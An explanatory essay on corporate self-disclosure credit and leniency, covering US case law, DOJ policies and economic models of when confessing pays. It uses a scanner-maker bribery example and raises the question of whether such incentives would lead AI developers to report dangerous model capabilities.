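# Voluntary self-disclosure credit and leniency in corporate enforcement, and whether they would work for AI developers

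## What does it mean for a company to report itself?

A company makes a voluntary self-disclosure when it reports its own violation to an authority that did not yet know of it, without being compelled to. Enforcement authorities encourage such reports by promising leniency, which can range from a smaller fine to full immunity. The US Department of Justice first promised leniency in 1978, to companies that had fixed prices, and now offers it for nearly every federal crime a company can commit. Brazil, Britain, Canada, France and Singapore have similar programs, though *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) judges the American ones the most developed. According to the department's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, the chapter of its manual on charging companies, self-reports help prosecutors find misconduct they might have missed and convict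 the individuals behind it. They also push companies to fix the problems their own audits find.

Suppose a compliance officer, whose job is to make sure the company obeys the law, is reviewing expense claims at a maker of hospital scanners. She finds a series of payments to a consultant abroad. The consultant is the brother-in-law of the official who buys equipment for that country's public hospitals. The regional sales manager who approved the payments won a large contract two months later. Company policy forbids bribery, and the manager had attended the training on it. Nobody outside the company knows what the compliance officer has found.

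The company can say nothing, which is usually lawful in itself. The federal offense of misprision, which covers hiding another person's felony, requires an active step to conceal the crime, such as shredding a file, and the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2013) notes that failing to report is not enough. The company can also repair the damage quietly by dismissing the manager, stopping the payments and tightening its controls, then wait to see whether anyone asks. Or it can report the misconduct to the Justice Department.

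Andrews and colleagues, who write from White & Case, a law firm that advises companies on whether to report, describe the tradeoff. A company that reports and gets the best available result still gives up its profit from the crime and pays lawyers through an investigation whose length and scope it cannot foresee. The Department also publishes the outcome, and private lawsuits may follow. If the company stays silent, the Department may never find out, and a company caught later can still earn a good part of the reduction by cooperating. Economists account for the chance of detection when they value a penalty. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, count a $4,000 fine with a 25 percent chance of detection as an expected fine of $1,000, so on money alone, confessing would have to cost less than $1,000 to be worthwhile. Andrews and colleagues write that some companies disclose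 and others do not, but they give no numbers. The number that stay silent is unknown because companies that keep their secret cannot be counted.

### Why the company answers for its manager

The scanner maker's board would have forbidden anyone to pay a bribe, but that is not a defense under US federal law.

Some early writers on the common law held that a corporation could not commit a crime, though its members could. The Supreme Court settled the matter for federal law in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). Traffic managers at the railroad had agreed to refund 5 cents of the published 23-cent rate on every 100 pounds of sugar shipped from New York to Detroit, so that a Detroit dealer would not send his sugar by water instead. The Elkins Act of 1903 made such rebates a crime and treated the managers' acts as the railroad's own. A jury convicted the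 company, which was fined $108,000, and its assistant traffic manager, who was fined $6,000.

The railroad objected that the fine would fall on innocent shareholders, and that a crime could not be attributed to the company because no board has the power to authorize one. The Supreme Court replied that companies already paid damages for wrongs their employees committed in the course of their work, even against express orders, and that criminal liability went "only a step farther". The Court also reasoned that punishing only individuals had not stopped the rebates, because the railroads kept the benefit.

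Courts have since applied the rule far beyond railroads. Prosecutors must show that the employee acted within the scope of his duties and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. The second condition is easy to meet. In a 1985 case that the Department of Justice cites to its prosecutors, a company argued that the guilty employee had acted only from personal ambition. The appeals court upheld the conviction because his advancement depended on the company's doing well. The same reasoning would cover a sales manager who broke the law to earn a bonus. A compliance program does not remove the liability, even if it prohibited the act. The Congressional Research Service notes that many state codes are narrower and may require the involvement of senior management.

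So the scanner maker would have little to argue at trial. Its fate depends mostly on prosecutors, who have wide discretion. The Department of Justice lists eleven factors for them to weigh, including the seriousness of the offense, how far the wrongdoing had spread, the quality of the compliance program and whether the company reported itself. A company with good controls and one rogue employee may escape charges without any special policy. But it cannot know that in advance, so a firm promise about how prosecutors will use their discretion has some value.

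### How a case can end

Much corporate wrongdoing never reaches a criminal prosecutor. A civil penalty is money that an agency or a court orders a company to pay the government for breaking a rule. It usually requires proof that the violation more likely than not took place, and it does not result in a conviction. A criminal fine requires a prosecutor and either a guilty plea or proof beyond reasonable doubt. The fine may be the smaller part of the punishment. A court cannot jail a company, but it can place it on probation for up to five years, order it to compensate victims and confiscate its property. Agencies can then bar the company from government contracts and federally funded health programs, which could hurt a maker of hospital scanners more than any fine. Leniency therefore offers the most to a company that fears a conviction, and much less to one that faces at most a modest civil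 penalty.

A criminal investigation of a company that did break the law can end in four main ways:

- A conviction, which usually follows a guilty plea, since few corporate cases go to trial.
- A deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges in court but hold them back while the company meets set conditions. These typically include a payment and reforms, and sometimes an outside monitor. If the company keeps its side, the prosecutors drop the charges.
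- A non-prosecution agreement, which has much the same conditions, except that prosecutors file no charge and the contract stays with the parties.
- A declination, which is a decision not to charge the company despite evidence of a crime, sometimes on condition that it repays its profits.

The two kinds of agreement exist because prosecutors wanted an option between a declination, which can let a guilty company off with no consequence, and a conviction, which can ruin employees and investors who had no part in the crime.

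Andrews and colleagues describe three foreign-bribery cases from 2016 that had different outcomes. Akamai Technologies, an internet company, reported promptly, cooperated and surrendered its gains to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and the Justice Department closed its inquiry without charges. General Cable also reported in good time and cooperated, but its senior executives had knowingly failed to put controls on payments that ran for ten years and earned the company more than $50 million. It received a non-prosecution agreement and a $20 million penalty, half the minimum under the sentencing guidelines. Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft maker, did not report. It paid more than $107 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, with a penalty 20 percent below the guideline minimum. The sums are not comparable because the bribes differed in scale, but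 General Cable's case shows that reporting does not guarantee that a company will avoid charges or penalties when executives were involved.

None of these endings protects the people who committed the crime. The Department of Justice instructs prosecutors not to shield individuals in a settlement with their employer, except in extraordinary circumstances or where an approved exception applies, such as antitrust leniency. Under the department's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* of May 2025, a company had to hand over the facts about everyone involved, however senior, to count as cooperating fully. If someone at the scanner maker's head office knew about the consultant, reporting may expose one of the executives who must decide whether to report.

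### Four arrangements that look alike

"Self-reporting" covers several arrangements that work differently, so evidence about one is weak evidence about another. Small changes to the scanner maker's case illustrate these arrangements.

The bribe itself falls under a system of credit for voluntary reports. Every company that meets the conditions can get the reduction, even if others have reported first. The company must report before the authority knows of the violation, cooperate, fix the cause and repay its gains. A disclosure made only to a regulator generally earns no such credit from criminal prosecutors, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ announces its first Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), although the SEC and the Environmental Protection Agency run their own disclosure programs.

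Now suppose that, instead of paying a bribe, the manager had agreed prices with a rival scanner maker. Antitrust law offers immunity to the first company that reports a cartel. This encourages companies to report because each fears that the other will confess first. A company that broke the law alone does not have this reason to report.

If the officer had instead found that a scanner was giving patients radiation burns, the company would have had to report it, because federal rules require makers of medical devices to report serious injuries. This is called mandatory incident reporting. The law penalizes companies that fail to report, as California, New York and Illinois now do for large AI developers, and it need not reward those that comply. Such a duty can also disqualify a company from credit for voluntary disclosure. The Department of Justice tells prosecutors that a disclosure is voluntary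 only if the company had no earlier obligation to make it, whether from a regulation, a contract or a past settlement. The March 2026 policy, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) summarizes it, excludes only conduct that the company already had to disclose to the Department itself. A company that already had to report to another agency could therefore lose the credit under the first wording but keep it under the second.

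Last, imagine that a technician set a scanner's dose too high during installation and noticed before any patient used it. Perhaps nobody broke a law, so there is nothing to be lenient about, but other technicians would benefit from hearing of the mistake. Non-punitive reporting systems collect this kind of information to prevent accidents, without involving a prosecutor. Whoever runs the system promises, within limits, not to use a report to punish the person who sent it. In US aviation, pilots and mechanics send such reports to NASA, which has no power to discipline them and removes their names before sharing what it has learned.

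### The American programs since 1978

The United States built up its programs for companies that report themselves over almost fifty years:

- 1978: The Justice Department's Antitrust Division opened an amnesty program for companies that confess to cartels, and substantially rewrote it in 1993.
- 1991: The US Sentencing Commission's guidelines for organizations took effect, under which a convicted company that had reported itself receives a lower fine.
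- 1995: The Environmental Protection Agency adopted its audit policy, which waives or cuts civil penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations.
- 2016: The Justice Department's Criminal Division began a pilot program for foreign bribery, its first formal framework for self-reports of that crime.
- March 2026: The Department of Justice issued a single policy for corporate crime of every kind except antitrust violations, which stay under the program that dates from 1978.

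Before the 2016 pilot, a company that reported a foreign bribe could hope for leniency but had no published standard for judging its chances, according to Andrews and colleagues. The Department of Justice now makes a much firmer offer, stating on its *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies* page that it "will decline to prosecute" a company that meets its conditions, unless there are aggravating circumstances. DLA Piper nonetheless concludes that the new policy leaves the traditional calculation about whether to report fundamentally unchanged, in part because prosecutors still decide what counts as aggravating.

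Companies that train the most capable AI models can learn from their own tests that a safeguard has failed or that a model has a dangerous capability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. They can learn this well before any regulator could. Would a promise of leniency lead them to report these findings, as it is meant to lead the scanner maker to report its bribe?

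## When does it pay an offender to confess?

Economists begin with the punishment an offender can expect. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated crime as a choice like any other, which a person makes if he expects to gain more from it than from spending his time and money elsewhere. The threat he faces depends on the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment. For a company, let p be the detection probability, the chance that the authority finds the violation if the company says nothing, and let F be the full sanction that follows. If the scanner maker's bribe carries a sanction of $100 million and the Justice Department has a 20 percent chance of finding it, the expected sanction, pF, is $20 million. A company that cared only about money and average outcomes would pay the bribe for a contract that earned it $30 million, but not for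 one that earned it $10 million.

Becker asked how a government should choose p and F. Detectives and courts cost money, while a fine only transfers it, so a government can lower p, raise F in proportion and deter the same offenses for less. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, a $10,000 fine with a 10 percent chance of detection deters as well as a $4,000 fine with a 25 percent chance. With the higher fine, the government pays for fewer inspectors, and 90 percent of offenders escape instead of 75 percent.

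### The least an authority must offer

In Becker's model, an offender has no decision to make after the offense. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds the option of reporting it. People in this model differ in how much they would gain from a harmful act. The authority examines a fraction p of the population, and an examination always reveals the truth. An offender who keeps quiet pays a sanction F if he is examined and nothing otherwise, so his expected sanction is pF. One who reports himself pays a smaller sanction, r, and the authority does not examine him. An offender therefore reports if r is no more than pF.

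Before acting, the offender knows he can expect to pay the smaller of r and pF, so he offends only if his gain is at least that much. If the authority sets r equal to pF, he still expects to pay pF. The same people therefore offend as without leniency, but now all of them report. (Setting r just below pF gives anyone who is indifferent a reason to report, and barely weakens deterrence.) Arun Malik published an independent analysis, about pollution, in 1993. Rablen and Samuel (2021), in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, credit both papers with showing that an authority can get the same compliance for less money.

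For the scanner maker, the expected cost of silence, pF, is $20 million. With a 75 percent discount, reporting costs $25 million, so the company keeps quiet. The discount has to reach 80 percent before reporting costs no more than silence.

With a discount of d, an offender who reports pays r = (1 − d)F. This is no more than pF, the expected fine for staying silent, when d is at least 1 − p. The discount needed therefore depends only on the chance of detection, not on the size of the fine. If that chance is 20 percent, a 75 percent discount is too small even when the fine is doubled to $200 million, because reporting would cost $50 million and silence an expected $40 million. This is a drawback of Becker's economical policy of rare inspections and heavy fines, since a government that cuts p from 25 to 10 percent must raise its discount from 75 to 90 percent to get any reports. Kaplow and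 Shavell thought that real discounts were often too modest because many offenders had a good chance of escaping punishment.

The rule describes an offender acting alone, but accomplices may race one another to report, as participants did in *Ordered Leniency*, an experiment with groups of offenders.

### What the authority gets in return

Imagine 1,000 companies, of which 100 have paid bribes, with p and F as before. Without leniency, the authority examines 200 companies, finds about 20 of the bribes and collects $2 billion. With r at $20 million, all 100 offenders report and pay the same $2 billion in total. The authority then examines a fifth of the other 900 companies, or 180, so it conducts 20 fewer examinations and learns of five times as many bribes. It finds no bribes in those 180 examinations, but it cannot drop them, because p would then be zero and no offender would have a reason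 to report and pay $20 million.

Saved effort, one of the two gains that Kaplow and Shavell identify, depends on how the authority works. If the police already know of a crime and are looking for the culprit, one confession ends the search. But if officers stand at the roadside watching for speeding, confessions save almost nothing, since the officers must stay there to deter everyone else. The authority also has to pay to process a report from every offender, including, at p = 0.2, the 80 percent it would never have caught. At that detection rate, leniency saves money only if an examination costs more than four times as much as handling a report and its payment. A corporate bribery inquiry probably exceeds that threshold easily, but an inquiry into an illegal left turn may not.

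The other gain is that offenders bear less risk. In the example, 100 companies each pay $20 million for certain, whereas before, 20 paid $100 million and the rest paid nothing. A company that dislikes risk might pay $25 million for this certainty, in which case a 75 percent discount would be enough. The minimum discount is therefore exactly 1 − p only for an offender who is neutral about risk. It is higher for one who enjoys risk, as Becker thought many criminals did. He cited estimates from state data on seven felonies that the number of offenses usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. In his theory, this implies that offenders prefer risk. But the felonies were crimes such as burglary and robbery, so the estimates are poor evidence of how company boards view risk.

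Leniency can also reduce what the public spends on prisons. The authority can threaten silent offenders with prison while letting those who report pay a fine instead. The threat still deters, although nobody goes to prison in Kaplow and Shavell's basic model.

*Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes 1999) identifies another benefit of self-reporting when harm continues after the offense. A company that reports a chemical leak always cleans it up, while a company that keeps quiet does so only if the authority catches it. If the chance of being caught, p, is 20 percent, four in five unreported leaks would never be cleaned up. The paper also notes that the government can threaten silent companies with stiffer penalties at no cost, so it needs less enforcement to deter the same number of violations. In later work, which Rablen and Samuel summarize, Innes found that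 offenders who intend to report spend less on hiding what they did.

The cost of repairing the harm also affects whether an offender gains by reporting. Suppose the clean-up costs $10 million. A company that reports pays a reduced fine, r, plus $10 million. A company that stays silent has a 20 percent chance of paying $110 million (the full $100 million fine plus the clean-up), or $22 million on average. It will report only if r is $12 million or less, so the discount on the fine must be at least 88 percent. An 88 percent discount does not weaken deterrence, because the offender still pays $22 million in total. Other costs that follow a report, such as private lawsuits and lost customers, also raise the discount needed.

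### When the offer is too generous

If an authority offers a larger discount than it needs to get reports, it can make bribery profitable. Suppose it gives the scanner maker's industry a 95 percent discount, so that r is $5 million. A company considering a bribe for a contract worth $12 million would not have paid it when the expected sanction was $20 million. Now it can pay the bribe, win the contract, confess and keep $7 million.

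The Justice Department's requirement that companies repay their gains guards against this, because the repayment counts toward r. It also limits which companies will report. A company that calculated as Becker supposed would have broken the law only for a gain of more than $20 million. If reporting costs it at least that gain, staying silent is cheaper. The offer can then attract only companies that misjudged the odds, or whose employees broke the law without the board choosing to.

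The problem grows when offenders face different chances of detection. *Fairness and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Friehe, 2006) assumes that an offender learns how likely he is to be caught only after the act, for instance by noticing a witness. Each offender then compares r with his own expected sanction, and only those more likely to be caught report. To see the effect on deterrence, suppose F stays at $100 million but p varies evenly among offenders from zero to 40 percent, so the average is still 20 percent.

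| Discount | Cost of reporting (r) | Share of offenders who report | Expected sanction before the offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $40 million | none | $20 million |
| 70% | $30 million | 25% | $18.75 million |
| 80% | $20 million | 50% | $15 million |
| 90% | $10 million | 75% | $8.75 million |
| 100% | nothing | all | nothing |

The first quarter of the reports reduces the expected sanction by only $1.25 million, while the last quarter reduces it by $8.75 million. The early reports come from the offenders the authority was most likely to catch anyway. Friehe concludes that some leniency is worthwhile even if it saves no enforcement money, as long as society minds seeing guilty people go free. This result supports a discount that brings in some offenders, which is a much weaker claim than saying every offender should have a reason to report.

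A discount large enough to induce confessions to very hard-to-detect offenses can weaken deterrence of other offenses. If p is 2 percent, pF is $2 million and the discount must be at least 98 percent to induce a confession. For that offense alone, a 98 percent discount would do no harm, because the expected sanction was only $2 million to begin with. But authorities usually publish one offer for many kinds of offense. Where p is 50 percent, the same discount would cut the expected sanction from $50 million to $2 million.

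An authority that can tell these cases apart does not have to make this choice. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the reduction should be large when the police have little evidence and small when they already have a lot. If an inquiry raises the scanner maker's chance of detection from 20 to 60 percent, a 40 percent discount becomes enough. But the authority often cannot tell how likely an offender is to be caught. Innes, in another paper that Friehe summarizes, found that leniency helps even then. Enforcement strict enough to deter offenders who are hard to catch can punish those who are easy to catch too heavily, and leniency reduces that punishment without weakening deterrence for the others.

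The case for offering little leniency also weakens inside a company, where the person who breaks the law is not the one held responsible for it. In a model of corporate crime, Angelucci and Han find that an authority can strengthen deterrence by giving employees who confess a penalty below their expected sanction, even though this makes misconduct more tempting to them.

### Testing the assumptions

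The rule assumes that the company knows p. In practice the company compares r with the sanction it expects, and its estimate may be wrong. Authorities may not disclose the probability of detection, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, and it can depend on things that outsiders do not fully understand. If the scanner maker's board thinks the chance of detection is 10 percent when it is really 20, the company will need a 90 percent discount to confess. The authority may not know p either, because it never sees the offenses it misses, so it cannot easily tell whether its offer is large enough.

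The value of p may also change once reports come in. The authority may decide to spend less on enforcement, and if p falls to 10 percent, an 80 percent discount no longer makes confessing worthwhile. This is why compliance can fall under a leniency program that is good for society overall. Rablen and Samuel studied the problem in markets with few firms, where the authority resets p after introducing leniency. When an audit cost the same regardless of firm size, compliance rose in sufficiently competitive markets and fell in concentrated ones. When the cost grew with firm size, the pattern reversed.

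A report may also change how often the authority inspects that company in future. Stafford's *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* models an authority that is more lenient toward companies after they have reported. In the model, companies looked harder for accidental violations, and reported and repaired more of them. Under some conditions, though, they substituted self-policing for deliberate compliance.

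F is no more certain than p. If the scanner maker could count on the 20 percent reduction that Embraer got without reporting, F would fall to $80 million and pF to $16 million, and the discount for reporting would have to be 84 percent of the original fine. Every concession to companies that cooperate late increases the discount needed to induce an early report.

Detection does not guarantee punishment. Kaplow and Shavell allow for examinations that wrongly clear a guilty person, in which case the offender multiplies pF by the chance that the case against him succeeds. If a quarter of the guilty go free after an investigation, the scanner maker's expected sanction is $15 million and the discount must reach 85 percent. A stricter standard of proof should therefore call for a larger discount, so a criminal prosecutor would have to offer more than a civil agency for the same fine and chance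 of discovery.

The risk of wrongly condemning an innocent company sets a lower limit on r. If an examination makes this mistake 5 percent of the time, an innocent company faces an expected sanction of $1 million. If confessing cost less than that, the company would save money by confessing to something it had not done. Friehe rules out such offers from the start.

The model so far assumes that the authority closes the file after every report, which would invite partial confessions. Suppose a company that has committed a major offense can report it and pay $20 million, or admit only to a minor offense and pay $5 million. Kaplow and Shavell show that the authority should continue to examine companies that admit to minor offenses and impose the maximum sanction on those that lied. In this example, it would examine 20 percent of the companies that report nothing, about 16 percent of those that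 report the minor offense and none of those that report the major one. A company that lied would pay $5 million and face a 16 percent risk of losing another $95 million, for an expected total of about $20 million, the same as if it had told the truth. Leniency therefore saves less investigation than the simple model implies, because the authority still has to check whether confessions are complete.

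The company must also believe that the authority will keep its promise. A confession raises the chance of detection to 100 percent, and the company cannot take it back. Suppose the authority offers a 90 percent discount but might impose the full $100 million anyway. Reporting then pays only if the chance of that is below about 11 percent. Even with full immunity on offer, reporting does not pay if the company thinks the authority is more likely to break its word than to have discovered the offense on its own. A board that remembers General Cable's penalty after a timely report may well raise its estimate of the risk that the authority will break its word.

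People do not always decide whether to report as coldly as the theory assumes. In *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling* (Friesen and Gangadharan, 2012), participants did a production task in which accidents could happen. Some had to report their accidents, and others could choose whether to. Dishonesty was common, but participants reported more often when reporting was compulsory. Friesen and Gangadharan infer that a dislike of lying motivates people more than any wish to volunteer the truth. Someone who is required to report and declares that nothing happened is lying, whereas someone who is free not to report can just keep quiet. It is uncertain how far this applies to a board acting on legal advice.

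Finally, no discount can get an offender to report an offense he doesn't know about. Kaplow and Shavell note, for example, that a firm may not realize that a chemical it uses is on the list of regulated toxic substances.

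## What changes when a company must first discover its own wrongdoing?

The offender in Kaplow and Shavell's model knows what he has done, but a company often does not know what its employees have done. The scanner maker's sales manager knew about the bribe from the day he approved it. The company learned of it only because it pays someone to read expense claims, which it could have chosen not to do.

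An enforcement regime therefore has to get a company to do several things at different times. Before any crime occurs, the company can make bribery harder or less rewarding, for example by tightening its controls on payments or tying bonuses to long-run profit instead of this year's sales. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) calls these preventive measures and distinguishes them from policing measures (monitoring, investigating and reporting), which raise the chance of catching a guilty employee. A simple fine is usually enough to encourage prevention. A company that expects to pay for the harm its employees do will adopt whatever controls are worth their cost, and it knows its own business better than a court does. Policing is harder to encourage because it also produces evidence against the company.

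### Why a company might choose not to look

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, pointed out that monitoring employees can raise a company's expected penalties as well as lower them, because the company is strictly liable for its employees' crimes, whatever it did to prevent them. Employees who fear discovery commit fewer crimes, but the authorities learn of more of the crimes that still happen.

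Arlen and Kraakman give an example in which monitoring reduces the number of crimes from five to three but raises the chance of detection from 20 to 50 percent. Suppose the crimes are bribes and each carries the scanner maker's sanction of $100 million. Without monitoring, the company expects to pay 5 × 20% × $100 million, or $100 million. With monitoring it expects to pay 3 × 50% × $100 million, or $150 million, plus the cost of the monitoring. It is better off not looking, although looking would prevent two bribes. A sanction of $200 million would only widen the gap, from $50 million to $100 million. (An AI developer could have the same reason not to test a model for dangerous capabilities.)

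Even if a company stays silent about wrongdoing it finds, the government can learn of it in other ways. Prosecutors can subpoena the company's records, and a company has no Fifth Amendment right to withhold them. Some statutes provide payments to employees who report wrongdoing. In the case of Princeton Newport, a securities firm, the government used the firm's trading records and tapes of its traders' telephone calls.

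Monitoring can still save a company money if it deters enough crime, but the company will usually monitor too little. Suppose each bribe does $20 million of harm and carries a $60 million sanction, and monitoring cuts the number of bribes from five to two while raising the chance of detecting each one from a fifth to a third. The company's expected sanctions fall from $60 million to $40 million, so it will spend up to $20 million on monitoring. But the three bribes prevented would have done $60 million of harm. Tripling the sanction would make monitoring worth $60 million to the company too. However, the company would then expect to pay three times the harm for each remaining bribe, which could lead it to overspend on prevention or give up useful business.

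For monitoring to deter employees, they must also believe it is happening. In the earlier example with the $100 million sanction, imagined monitoring might be enough to keep the number of employees who pay bribes to three. If the company secretly does not monitor, it then expects to pay 3 × 20% × $100 million, or $60 million, instead of $150 million. Employees who cannot see the monitoring can work this out, so they may not be deterred even when the company does intend to monitor. A threat to report offenders is even less believable, because the company could carry it out only after the crime, when reporting would increase what it expects to pay.

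### Separate reductions for separate duties

Arlen and Kraakman propose a high default sanction for companies that neglect their policing duties and a lower residual sanction for those that fulfill them. The residual sanction equals the harm divided by the chance of detection, a standard formula that Polinsky and Shavell trace back to Bentham. If the harm is $20 million and the chance of detection is 50 percent, the sanction is $40 million. Even a company with excellent monitoring must pay it, because otherwise the company could audit itself thoroughly, reward its salesmen for winning contracts by any means, and keep the profits. For this reason, Arlen and Kraakman criticized the antitrust and environmental policies of the 1990s, which nearly exempted self-reporting companies from criminal punishment.

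The simplest version gives a single discount to companies that perform every duty, while a multi-tier version rewards each duty separately. The table applies their formulas to bribes that each do $20 million of harm. It assumes an 80 percent chance that the authority will find a bribe the company has found and hidden. The overall chance of detection is in parentheses.

| | Reports the bribes it finds | Hides the bribes it finds |
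|---|---|---|
| Monitored well | $40 million (50%) | $50 million (40%) |
| Did not monitor | $80 million (25%) | $100 million (20%) |

In every cell, the sanction times the chance of detection is $20 million, so monitoring no longer raises the expected cost of a bribe. Monitoring reduces the number of bribes from five to three, which lowers the company's expected cost from $100 million to $60 million. That saving is well above the $10 million cost of a monitoring program.

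Once the company has found a bribe, reporting it costs $40 million. Hiding it carries an 80 percent chance of a $50 million sanction, so the expected cost is also $40 million, and a slightly higher sanction for hiding would make the company prefer to report. The earlier condition that r be no more than pF still applies, but the chance of detection is now 80 percent because the company's own monitoring has created evidence. A 20 percent discount is therefore enough to get a report from a company that has already found the bribe. The reward for monitoring is much larger, because monitoring halves the sanction from $80 million to $40 million.

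Now suppose the authority replaces the table with a single discount, fining a company $40 million if it both monitors and reports, and $100 million otherwise. The scanner maker's managers fear that a regional office will hide a bribe, or that a court will wrongly find that they reported too late. If they expect to lose the discount, monitoring leaves them with expected fines of 3 × 40% × $100 million, or $120 million. The $10 million monitoring program brings the total to $130 million. Without monitoring they expect to pay $100 million, so they drop the program. Under the multi-tier scheme they would keep the reduction for monitoring, and their total would be $70 million.

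Cooperation needs its own reward because a company can still cooperate after the authority learns of the wrongdoing. A company that first hears of a bribe from a subpoena cannot self-report, but it can hand over the emails that would convict the manager. If only self-reports earned a discount, it would have no reason to help. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, therefore describes a regime that reduces liability for each of three duties a company meets: an effective compliance program, self-reporting and full cooperation.

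The sanctions in the table are minimums, and they are too low to stop a company from merely pretending to monitor. If employees think the company is monitoring, it still saves the $10 million the program would cost. To make pretending unprofitable, the authority would have to raise the sanctions for companies that did not monitor by about a sixth, to $93 million and $117 million.

Voluntary self-disclosure programs depart from this design by giving a company less credit if the authority finds the wrongdoing first, even if the company monitored well. Arlen and Kraakman show that this can lead to too much monitoring. Suppose a company pays $20 million if it finds a bribe first and $60 million if the government does, and each has a 25 percent chance. Three bribes then cost the company $60 million on average. If extra monitoring raised the total chance of detection to 75 percent and ensured that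 the company always found the bribe first, the average would fall to $45 million. The company would spend up to $15 million on that monitoring even if it deterred nobody. The advantage of these programs is that the court does not have to decide whether a company that reported nothing had found nothing.

All these schemes require courts to estimate probabilities that nobody observes. Arlen and Kraakman concede that hindsight makes this harder, since once a crime has come to light, its detection seems to have been likely all along. But they argue that a court can ask whether the company skipped a further measure that would have been worth its cost, much as in a negligence case, without having to design the ideal monitoring program. The default sanction can also be inexact, as long as it is high enough and courts seldom misjudge a company's monitoring.

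### Audits that become evidence

Environmental rules are so technical that nobody in a company may know whether it complies until it runs an audit. Occidental Petroleum estimated that it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaking emissions at four plants in Texas. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) describe how the Coors brewery in Golden, Colorado, paid for an audit and found that beer spilled during brewing was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors disclosed this, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations that it would never have discovered by itself.

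In their model, auditing raises the chance that the regulator will catch a violation. Suppose the chance rises from 15 to 30 percent, the harm is $3 million and the fine is $10 million. A company that has audited expects to pay $3 million in fines for a violation it leaves unrepaired, so it will make any repair that costs less than the harm. A company that has not audited expects to pay only $1.5 million, so it will not spend $2 million to find and fix a problem, even though doing so would prevent $3 million of harm. Some violations also cost more to repair than the harm they do. Finding one of these makes a fine more likely without benefiting the company.

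A fine of $10 million for companies that audit and $20 million for those that do not would solve the problem, but regulators can rarely observe how hard a company looked. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest using the paper trail as evidence of auditing. In their example, regulators find a revealing internal document in 70 percent of the cases they bring against companies that audited and in 20 percent of the others. A fine of $4 million with a document and $24 million without one would cost both kinds of company $3 million on average. (The article gives the lower fine as a third of the harm, but the arithmetic works only if it is one and a third times the harm.) This would reverse the usual approach in criminal law, where proof that a company knew of a violation normally makes its punishment heavier.

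The regulator could instead reward disclosure, which encourages companies to look because they can only disclose what they have found. The Environmental Protection Agency did this in its 1995 audit policy. It waived the part of the fine that reflects the violation's seriousness if the company had found the violation through a systematic audit, and cut that part by 75 percent if the company had found it some other way. The extra 25 percent was therefore a separate reward for auditing. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a company may disclose small violations hoping to keep inspectors away from serious ones.

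### Should the law keep audits secret?

Industry thought the federal policy too weak, and many states went further. At least 18 had some form of audit privilege by the end of 1996, according to Arlen and Kraakman, and Pfaff and Sanchirico counted 21 in 2000. A privilege keeps the audit report out of civil, criminal and administrative cases, usually only if the company promptly reports and corrects the violations it found. Some states also granted immunity from penalties for those violations.

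The case for privilege follows from Arlen's argument, because auditing does not increase a company's liability if nobody can use the audit against it. But the privilege also protects guilty employees. In the bribery example, monitoring reduced the number of bribes from five to three because employees feared punishment. If prosecutors cannot use what the company finds, employees have less to fear and more of them will offend. The government must also spend money to rediscover what the company already knows. Because it is still unlikely to succeed, it needs very large fines, which some companies could not pay.

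A narrower rule would let prosecutors use the company's findings against employees but not against the company. In theory, this removes the company's reason not to investigate, without protecting the guilty. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that any company would trust it. Prosecutors would have to ignore what they had learned, including the fact that a crime took place, and build any case against the company from scratch.

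The law professor David Dana objected to immunity for a different reason, that it weakens the incentive to prevent violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico reply that the government can encourage audits without this side effect if it raises fines for companies that do not investigate, instead of forgiving those that do. Dana also came to favor higher fines for violations that outsiders detect. On this point, critics of immunity and advocates of self-auditing disagree less than the political fight over state laws suggests.

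### Punishing people as well as companies

In Arlen's account, the main reason to give companies credit for policing is to catch the people who commit the crimes. Employees often cannot pay a fine as large as the harm they cause, and a company can dismiss them but not imprison them. *Battle for Our Souls* (Arlen and Kornhauser, 2023) adds evidence from psychology that people seldom weigh the costs and benefits of breaking a law. They decide quickly, and can pursue their own interest without guilt unless the legal rule is at the front of their minds. The employer largely controls whether employees have the rule in mind, through sales targets, time pressure and how it treats offenders. Arlen and Kornhauser conclude that corporate and individual liability are both needed, so that the company does not profit from the crime and guilty individuals face a substantial risk of conviction.

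In the Corporate Crime Reporter interview *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Turning Corporate Criminals into Corporate Cops*, Arlen defends leniency against the objection that it lets companies escape punishment by handing over employees. She argues that if prosecutors punished every company they caught as harshly as the law allows, companies would stop reporting and cooperating, and there would be fewer cases against individuals. She limits the case for rewards to companies whose owners and senior managers are not implicated. A smaller corporate fine gives guilty executives little reason to expose themselves.

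Even innocent managers may not act as the models assume, because they bear much of the burden of monitoring while the shareholders pay the fine. Arlen and Kraakman would address this with separate incentives, such as liability for supervisors or rewards for employees who report. In *Criminally Bad Management*, Buell (2017) likewise says that managers' power over employees makes them prime targets for incentives to control crime, even when they commit none themselves.

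Another objection is that companies will adopt compliance programs for show. The scanner maker's policy and training did not stop its manager, and may do little except help the company blame him. Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, uses such shifts of risk between companies and their agents to explain how corporate criminal law developed.

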